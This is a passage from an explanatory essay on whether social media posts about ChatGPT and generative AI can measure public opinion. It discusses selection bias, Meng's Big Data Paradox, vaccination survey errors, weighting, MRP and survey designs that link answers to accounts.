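Reposts made up 73% of the collection, and the 82,009 reposts contained only 4,700 different texts, an average of about 17 copies each. Li and colleagues kept the reposts because they wanted to show the conversation as it unfolded. That is reasonable for studying what people on X saw, but it means one popular complaint can count hundreds of times, and the 45% may largely reflect a single controversy.

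How they cleaned the data may also have affected the result. To keep only English posts, they removed any post with a character outside the basic set used for plain English text. This cut the collection almost in half, even though they had searched only for English posts. The filter probably removed many English posts that contained emoji or curly quotation marks, and people who use emoji may differ in tone from people who don't.

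There seems to be no national survey about generative AI in libraries to compare with these posts. The 45% is close to the 51% of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, but the two figures measure different things, so the similarity means little. The posts do show that social media does not consistently lean one way on AI. A researcher who concluded from the launch tweets that users are too favourable, and corrected for that, would make the library figures less accurate if they were already too negative.

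### Does the hostility come from a vocal minority?

By 2026, hostility to AI was easy to find online. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of Reddit, describes anti-AI communities that have grown quickly and the insults that have spread with them, including "slop" for poor AI-generated content, "clanker" for AI systems and "AI bros" for people who promote them. Some opponents also build tools to stop companies from collecting their work and training models on it.

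A common response is that these critics are few but loud, meaning both that few people are hostile to AI and that those few write a disproportionate share of the posts. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) make this claim in *Dream Machine*, a book about AI and creative work. They cite 2024 YouGov polling but don't test the claim.

Whether few people are hostile to AI depends on what counts as hostility. In the United States, 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew. But someone can be concerned about AI without wanting to ban it or insult the people who use it, and Pew's question doesn't separate these attitudes. The figure therefore doesn't prove that the public shares critics' anger, though it is too high for enthusiasts to dismiss every complaint as the work of a fringe.

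A small group very likely writes most of the hostile posts, because a small group writes most posts of every kind. The same is presumably true of praise. In the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the loudest people on Twitter were more often favourable than unfavourable, and "vocal minority" would have described them equally well.

A little evidence suggests that active members of some online communities are more critical of AI than people who only read. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports interviews with people who use question-and-answer sites and similar forums. Those who mainly browsed were more favourable to AI than more engaged members, who defended their standing and relationships in the community. But the interviews were few, and people who have spent years answering strangers' questions have an unusual amount to lose from a machine that does the same.

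Woodbridge and O'Hare also cite an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, in which 86% said they used generative AI, and a British government consultation on copyright and AI. Of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations who answered the consultation through its website, 88% wanted AI companies to license all the work they use, and only 3% backed the government's preferred approach. Adobe sells AI tools, and people chose to answer the consultation, much as they choose to tweet, so neither the 86% nor the 88% is a safe estimate for creators in general. Both figures could be accurate despite seeming to conflict, because an illustrator can use an image generator and still want its maker to pay for the pictures it was trained on.

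To test whether critics of AI are a vocal minority, a researcher could ask a probability sample of adults separate questions about concern, opposition to AI and contempt for people who use it, then ask permission to look at their Twitter accounts. Pew did something similar with about a thousand Twitter users in 2021. If opponents wrote 60% of the posts about AI, they would be a vocal minority if they made up 15% of adults, but not if they made up 55%. The researcher should also check whether the most active critics write a larger share of the criticism than the most active enthusiasts write of the praise.

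The main obstacle is sample size. Only 18% of American adults use X, so a survey of 5,000 people would include about 900 users. If one in ten had posted about AI, the researcher would have 90 people to study, too few to say much about the hostile ones.

### Posts and a survey in China

In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) used both survey answers and social media posts. They developed a ten-item questionnaire about trust and tested it on 934 people in December 2025. They also analysed 595,403 posts about the social effects of generative AI, published between January 2023 and September 2024 on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter.

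The survey answers showed three related kinds of trust. People may trust a system because it is capable, because it responds to them considerately, or because it explains itself and gives sources they can check. Respondents who knew more about AI, used it more often or used it for more purposes tended to trust it more.

On Weibo, posts about work and productivity became less common, while education and emotional interaction attracted more attention. Lai and colleagues found no systematic change in how favourable the posts were after adjusting for the mix of topics and sources. This adjustment removes the effect of changing topics, but not the effect of changes in who was posting within each type of source.

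The study can't show whether the posts match public opinion. More than a year passed between the last post and the survey, the researchers did not ask for respondents' Weibo accounts, and a stance on AI's social effects differs from trust in a chatbot. The survey sample was also unusual. Its members came from an online panel and averaged 29 years old, two-thirds had a university degree, and the researchers excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

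Lai and colleagues used a survey to measure how much individuals trusted AI, and posts to show which subjects people were discussing in public. They point out that an issue can be prominent in public discussion but matter little when people decide whether to trust a system. For example, the high school students and teachers they interviewed gave privacy, copyright and the stakes of a task as reasons for caution, but these are not among the three kinds of trust in the survey.

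### Why were individualist countries more critical?

Rauchfleisch and colleagues also compared countries by giving each user the cultural scores of the country in the user's profile, on scales from 0 to 100 devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. One scale measures individualism, or how far people see themselves as independent rather than as members of a group. The researchers expected users from individualist countries to be more favourable to ChatGPT, but found that they were less favourable.

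For each extra point of individualism, the coefficient was −0.003 for favourable rather than neutral tweets and 0.006 for unfavourable rather than neutral ones. These small effects add up because countries can differ by 50 points or more. Starting from the overall mix of tweets, a country 50 points more individualist would have about 26% favourable tweets instead of 31%, and about 24% unfavourable ones instead of 18%.

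Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that people in individualist cultures may see ChatGPT as a threat to their autonomy, creativity or jobs, while people elsewhere think more about benefits to the community. The tweets also fit another possible explanation, that people in individualist countries are more willing to criticise things in public.

In a survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, more individualist Americans had more positive attitudes to AI. This seems to contradict the result above, but the two studies use "individualist" differently. In the survey, individualists are people who think everyone should look after themselves without help or interference from society, which is largely a view about the role of government. Someone can score low on that scale and still live a very independent life in a very individualist country.

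The studies also compare different things. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared people within one country, while Rauchfleisch and colleagues compared countries. A pattern across countries may not hold among the people within them, and assuming that it does is called the *ecological fallacy*. Such patterns can even reverse, as they did in the American survey. Among the public, more individualist people had more positive attitudes to AI, yet the technology students were much keener on AI than the public despite being about half a standard deviation less individualist.

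Twitter adds a further problem, because the people who tweet may not be typical of their countries. Suppose that in two countries, 60% of individualists and 40% of other people like a chatbot. In the first country, 80% of people are individualists, so 56% of the population like it. In the second, only 20% are, so 44% like it. Suppose also that all kinds of people tweet in the first country, but mainly technology enthusiasts tweet in the second. If 70% of those enthusiasts like the chatbot, tweets will be more favourable in the second, less individualist country, even though its population likes the chatbot less and individualists in both countries like it more than other people do.

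The enthusiasts in the second country may well be individualists. The model would still assign them their country's low score, because it has no data on their own values. In countries where few people use Twitter, those who do are likely to be further from the national average. More tweets can't solve this, because the individualism score varies only between countries, and the analysis covers just 117.

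The pattern between countries may still be real. Pew found less concern in many countries than in the highly individualist United States. Flanders and Nungsari cite evidence that trust in and acceptance of AI can be higher in emerging economies than in rich ones. In their own data, the group of countries with the most religious and traditional values had the most favourable average view. These surveys did not depend on who chose to tweet, and their results are consistent with the launch study. They don't show that individualism is the cause, because countries that differ in individualism also differ in wealth, age and much else.

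Flanders and Nungsari also found that views of AI varied more within their eleven groups than between them. Secular reasoning went with a favourable view of AI in one group, whose members were secular and politically moderate. Among people who trusted institutions and joined civic organisations, it seemed to go with a less favourable view, though that result was only suggestive. If the link between a value and views of AI can reverse from one group to another, a single national score for that value is a poor substitute for asking Twitter users what they believe.

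## Can weighting make a Twitter sample represent the public?

Pollsters rarely get a perfectly representative sample either, because many of the people they contact don't answer. They correct for this by *weighting*, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily and people from over-represented groups less. A researcher could do the same with people who tweet about ChatGPT, but having 1.6 million users instead of the thousand or so people in a typical poll hardly makes it easier.

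### Why more tweets don't remove the bias

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly what determines the gap between a sample's average and the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much people differ. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and holding the opinion. The formula is pure algebra, so it applies to tweets as well as random surveys, as long as the researcher has recorded people's opinions correctly.

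Suppose 260,000 of 260 million American adults post about a chatbot, so f is 0.001. If half of all adults like the chatbot, σ is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.158, so about 66% of the posters like the chatbot rather than 50%. A random sample of ten people has a typical error of 0.5 / √10, which is also 0.158, so it is about as good a guide to public opinion as the 260,000 posters.

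A correlation of 0.01 matters when so few people post. In this example, it means about 171,000 of the 130 million adults who like the chatbot post about it, compared with 89,000 of the 130 million who don't. It is quite believable that people who like a new product would be about twice as likely to post about it. Even if everyone who posted liked the chatbot, the correlation would be only 0.032.

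A researcher who treated these posters as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points around a figure that is 16 points too high. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way a larger biased sample makes researchers more confident in a wrong estimate.

Random selection avoids the problem because it makes the correlation extremely small, typically about one divided by the square root of the population, or 0.00006 for 260 million adults. When people select themselves, nothing keeps the correlation that low. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, data on half of America's eligible voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

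In the imaginary town of 10,000 adults, 61% of the 390 people who posted liked the chatbot, compared with 42% of all adults. By the same calculation, a sample of those 390 posters estimates the town's opinion about as accurately as a random sample of seven adults.

A researcher can't calculate the correlation from the tweets alone, because everyone in the sample posted. Finding it requires the true figure for the population, which is what the researcher is using the tweets to estimate.

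### A test on vaccinations

Researchers had a rare chance to check large samples against the true figure for COVID-19 vaccination, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted how many adults had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count.

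| Survey | Approximate number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

In April, a week of the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey had the widest margins of error, and those margins included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

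All three surveys used weighting. The Facebook survey's weights covered age and gender but not education or race, and people without a college degree were still under-represented by nearly 20 points. Leaving out education and race can't fully explain the errors, though, because the Household Pulse was weighted by both and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender. Its overestimate rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points at the time, so most of the difference must have come from how the surveys found their respondents. Ipsos recruits people by post from a national list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to those who have none. The Facebook survey invited people through their news feeds. It at least chose them at random, whereas no one randomly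 selects who tweets.

Smaller surveys also have large errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys of vaccination and found that 29 differed significantly from the official rate. The median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India the Facebook survey was 37 points too high on average, and a survey with about a tenth as many responses was 14 points too high. When tweets and a survey disagree about AI, the survey is usually the better guide to the population, but it may also be wrong.

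Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the American Facebook survey, objected to this verdict in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect changes and compare places. By early May, its ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. A random survey would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to do as well that summer. The same sample can therefore be much more useful for comparing places than for estimating the overall level.

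Their evidence about changes over time is less convincing. In most states, the survey's estimates and the official rates correlated above 0.8 over time. But the share of people who have ever had a vaccine can only go up, so any survey whose estimates kept rising would show a high correlation. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Opinions of AI can move in either direction, which makes them harder to track.

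### How weighting works

Programmers are 5% of the adults in the imaginary town but 51% of those who post. To correct for this, the researcher divides the number of adults in each group, usually known from a census, by the number of posters in that group. Each of the 200 programmers who posted stands for 500 / 200 = 2.5 adults, and each of the 190 other posters stands for 9,500 / 190 = 50 adults. The favourable posters are 160 programmers and 76 others, so they stand for 160 × 2.5 + 76 × 50 = 4,200 adults, or 42% of the town, which matches the true share of favourable adults.

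Weighting makes the result less precise because it then depends mainly on the 190 posters who aren't programmers. The weighted sample is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 210 people.

Weighting by several traits at once is harder. Four age groups, two sexes, four levels of education and fifty states make 1,600 combinations, and many would contain one poster or none. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) estimates the views of small groups partly from data on similar people. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 posters and four groups.

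| Group | Posters | Favourable posters | Prediction from age and education | MRP estimate | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 600 | 60% | 58% | 60% | 20% |
| Under 50, no degree | 300 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 33% |
| 50 or over, degree | 95 | 40% | 42% | 40% | 15% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 5 | 80% | 36% | 45% | 32% |

The regression first uses all the posters to estimate how support varies with age and education, and so predicts support in each group. It then combines this prediction with what people in the group posted. In this example the prediction counts as much as 20 posters, though in practice the model would estimate that number from the data. For older people without a degree, the estimate is (5 × 80% + 20 × 36%) / 25 = 45%. In the group with 600 posters, the prediction makes almost no difference.

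In the second step, post-stratification, the researcher multiplies each group's estimate by its share of all adults and adds up the results: 0.20 × 60% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.32 × 45% = 49%. The uncorrected figure is 55%. Simple weighting would have raised it to 60%, because the five older posters without a degree would have stood for almost a third of all adults.

### People who post and similar people who don't

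Both methods assume that within each group, the people who post think like the people who don't. Weighting gave the right answer for the town only because this was true there. Suppose instead that 60% of the posters who aren't programmers like the chatbot, but only 40% of all adults who aren't programmers do. The weighted figure is then 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 60% = 61%, which is 19 points too high even though the weighted sample has the right share of programmers.

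Weighting assumes that people who post think like others of the same age and education. This is doubtful for AI, because interest in the subject affects both what people think and whether they post. Imagine 100,000 graduates in their thirties, of whom 10,000 follow AI closely. Suppose 80% of those who follow AI closely and 35% of the rest like a chatbot, so 39.5% of all the graduates like it. If 1% of those who follow AI closely and 0.1% of the rest post about it, there will be 190 posters, 100 of whom follow AI closely, and about 59% of the posters will be favourable. Weighting by age and education can't correct this, because all 190 are in the same age and education group and get the same weight.

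People with a stake in AI cause a similar problem. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator is more likely to post about it than one of the same age and education who is fully booked. Weighting by occupation wouldn't separate them, and most users in the launch study have no identified occupation. The bias can go in either direction, depending on whether enthusiasts or people who feel threatened are more eager to post.

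A researcher could try to weight by interest in AI. A survey could measure how many people in the population are interested, but the researcher would also have to judge the interest of each person who posted. People with no interest hardly ever post about AI, and weighting cannot represent a group that is missing from the sample. In December 2022, that group included everyone who had not heard of ChatGPT.

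The assumption is more plausible for voting. In Britain, demographic differences, especially in age, seemed to explain why Twitter users voted differently from other people in 2015 and 2017. But even in politics the assumption may not hold everywhere because, as Cerina and Duch point out in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, people's choice of platform often depends directly on their political preferences.

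### Elections, with and without consoles

The best-known success of MRP with a very skewed sample is *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls*, in which Wei Wang and colleagues used daily opt-in polls of Xbox players during the 2012 US presidential campaign. The polls collected more than 750,000 responses in 45 days, but only 7% were from women, according to Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*. After correction with MRP, the estimates were in line with those of leading analysts who had combined hundreds of traditional polls.

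The Xbox polls had several advantages over tweets. Everyone answered the same question, so researchers didn't have to infer voting intentions from what people wrote. Players also reported their own demographic details, which are closely related to how people vote. Only 7% of the responses came from women, but that was still more than 50,000. Older women with no interest in games were presumably still rare, but the model relied only on the assumption that women who played voted like similar women who didn't. The equivalent assumption for Twitter, that people who post about ChatGPT feel the same about it as people who don't, is harder to justify.

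Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also adjusted the Xbox data for party affiliation. They found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, and little from people changing their minds. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues) likewise found that campaign events changed who answered polls more than how people intended to vote. Party affiliation helps correct for these shifts in who responds because it is fairly stable and closely related to the vote. A researcher studying reactions to a new AI system would need a similar measure, such as each user's attitude to new technology before the launch, but Twitter profiles don't provide one.

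Another study supports the Xbox result. In *Non-Representative Surveys*, Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017) used similar methods for the 2016 election and reported that a single corrected poll was at least as accurate as averages of traditional polls.

However, matching a sample to the population doesn't always work, even for elections. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans. The pollsters had chosen respondents who resembled a random selection of American adults in gender, race and other traits. The sample still understated Donald Trump's support in every state, and among people who had definitely voted, the typical error was about 12 points. Chooi calculates that the state samples, which ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, were only about as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22 people.

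The survey's final weights removed most of this error, but they used the election result, so nobody could have applied them before the election. Chooi proposes correcting the 2024 figures with the average correlation between supporting Trump and responding to the 2016 survey. This reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5. It worked because Trump's supporters were under-represented to a similar degree in both surveys.

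The equivalent for AI would be to measure how far tweets about one launch differed from public opinion and apply the same correction to the next. That would require a good survey from the first launch, with questions that match what people tweeted about, and the same kinds of people posting both times. But X's users in 2026 differ from Twitter's in 2022, and a new image generator would probably prompt more angry posts from illustrators than a new programming assistant.

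### Correcting tweets about health

Researchers have also tried weighting Twitter samples. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) used the language of 6 million Twitter users to predict four statistics for about 2,000 American counties: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of people in poor or fair health. They measured success by the correlation between the predictions and the real figures.

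Twitter users rarely state their age, income or education, so Giorgi and colleagues estimated these traits, along with gender, from the words people used. They then weighted the users in each county to match the census.

| Correction | Average correlation with the real figures |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Standard weighting by age | 0.487 |
| Standard weighting by education | 0.648 |
| Standard weighting by age, gender, income and education | 0.541 to 0.627, depending on the method |
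| Modified weighting by income and education | 0.676 |

Standard weighting often made the predictions worse, for two reasons. The software that guessed people's traits made them look too similar, so it put too few users in the oldest and richest groups. Some counties also had as few as 100 users, so a few people could receive very large weights. Giorgi and colleagues improved the results by spreading out the estimated traits to match survey data on Twitter's users, merging small groups, and making the weights less extreme.

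The improvement was largest for life satisfaction, where the correlation rose from 0.445 to 0.542. But the researchers had real figures to compare with, so they could choose the traits and settings that worked best. Someone weighting tweets about AI would have to make the same choices without knowing whether they improved the estimate. Giorgi and colleagues also trained their models to predict county statistics from language, so the models could learn to use words that go with poor health even if the people who wrote them were unusual. Calculating the percentage of favourable tweets involves no such training.

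### Choosing users and comparing changes

A researcher can also choose which users to include instead of weighting everyone. An and Weber (2015), in *Whom Should We Sense in "Social Sensing"*, tested this by using 2014 tweets to track flu and new unemployment claims in the United States. They first trained software to pick out tweets from people who said they or someone they knew had flu or had lost a job, rather than tweets about the news.

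An and Weber's flu predictions improved when they kept only users whose first name suggested a gender, even though this removed more than 60% of users. The predictions also improved when they gave more weight to states with relatively few Twitter users. In general, groups with more personal accounts and fewer organisations gave better results. Hardly any of these methods helped predict unemployment. Once the flu model included earlier official flu figures, adding tweets brought no significant improvement.

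Ordinary users who tweeted about their daily lives were the most useful for tracking flu. They were almost the opposite of the consultants and enthusiasts whose presence Rauchfleisch and colleagues consider a strength of Twitter. A researcher studying public opinion of AI might therefore learn more from someone who usually posts about football and mentions ChatGPT once than from someone who posts about AI every day. But people catch flu whether or not it interests them, while a sample of tweets about ChatGPT would still leave out users who didn't find it worth mentioning.

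An and Weber also describe a proposal by Emilio Zagheni and Ingmar Weber to estimate trends rather than levels. If tweets are always 19 points more favourable than the population, a fall in favourable tweets from 61% to 55% correctly shows a six-point fall in the population. Comparing trends in two places can remove even a bias that changes over time, provided it changes equally in both. Suppose the share of favourable tweets falls by ten points in one country and four in another, and four points of each fall come from enthusiasts losing interest and tweeting less. Opinion then fell by six points in the first country and did not change in the second, so the difference between the two countries is six points in both tweets and opinion.

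This method is unreliable in the weeks after a launch because the mix of people posting changes quickly, as it did in Japan after ChatGPT's launch. Comparing two countries wouldn't remove the bias if programmers joined early in one and students joined early in the other. The method is more promising for a short period long after a launch, when mostly the same people post each week.

### Estimating who takes part

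A more direct approach is to estimate each person's chance of being in the sample and weight that person by one divided by that chance. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance would then stand for a thousand people.

Researchers can estimate who uses a platform. *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?* (Ribeiro, Benevenuto and Zagheni, 2020) compared official statistics with the figures Facebook gives advertisers about how many users fit a description. Women, for example, made up 52.8% of Facebook's American users and 50.8% of the population. Facebook also appeared to have more users in their twenties and thirties than there were Americans of that age, perhaps because some people had several accounts. But these figures describe everyone who uses Facebook, so they can't correct for who chooses to write about a particular topic on it.

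Astuti (2022), in *A Bayesian algorithm for sample selection bias correction*, combines a large, skewed sample with the average from a representative survey and information about each group's chance of being in the sample. In 2,000 simulated populations, this reduced the error in the estimated spread of values by 29% on average, compared with treating the sample as representative. A researcher could use the method to add detail to a survey that reports only an average. But the simulations used exact chances of selection, which nobody knows for people who tweet about AI.

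Meng warns that estimates of this kind are very sensitive to errors in these chances. If someone's chance of posting is estimated at one in a thousand but is really one in 500, they will count for twice as much as they should. A survey could estimate the chances by asking people whether they had posted about ChatGPT, but if only one adult in a thousand had, a survey of 5,000 would find about five.

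To test whether people's opinions affect whether they respond, pollsters can randomly vary how hard they try to get an answer. If people who respond only after extra encouragement have different opinions from those who respond readily, those who never respond probably differ too. Chooi describes research by Michael Bailey that uses randomisation to estimate Meng's correlation for a poll. This would be much harder on Twitter, because a researcher would have to encourage a random group of people to tweet about AI and then find out what they posted.

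### Linking survey answers to accounts

The most informative design is a probability survey that asks people to share their Twitter accounts. Because the survey includes people who never post, the researcher can check whether those who post about AI think like people of the same age, education and occupation who don't post about it. The same design could also test whether critics of AI are a vocal minority.

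The survey would have to be very large, because 5,000 adults might include only about 90 who had posted about AI. If half of such people agreed to share their accounts, the researcher would have to survey about 56,000 adults, almost as many as in the election survey that Chooi analysed, to get 500 accounts. Even at $10 an interview, this would cost more than half a million dollars. People who refuse to share their accounts may also differ from those who agree, but the researcher could use their survey answers to measure the difference.

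Recruiting volunteers online is cheaper. Giorgi and colleagues estimated people's income using a model trained on data from 2,623 volunteers who had reported their income and shared their social media posts. A similar group could show how closely people's tweets about AI match their private opinions. But volunteers select themselves, so they couldn't show how people who post differ from the whole population.

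A researcher could also send a questionnaire to a random selection of people who had posted about ChatGPT on Twitter. If 5% replied, 10,000 messages would produce 500 responses at little cost. The answers would fill in missing ages and occupations, and might reveal a consultant's private doubts about a product he praises in public. But the survey would leave out people who never posted, and the people who replied might not be typical of those who had posted, given the low response rate.

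For most studies of a launch, the most practical choice is to add a few questions to a probability survey already under way. They could cover whether people have heard of the system, what they think of it and whether they have posted about it. With 5,000 respondents, the margin of error for the 90 or so who had posted about AI would be around ten points. That is precise enough to detect a 19-point gap between posters and everyone else, but not to explain it. This design doesn't require access to anyone's account, and it gives the researcher a national figure to compare with the tweets.

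Timing is the main difficulty, because researchers can't go back months later and ask people who didn't tweet what they thought in the first week. To measure opinions before and after a surprise launch, they would need a panel of people who had already agreed to answer repeated questions and share their Twitter accounts. They would also have to pay to maintain the panel through months when little happens.
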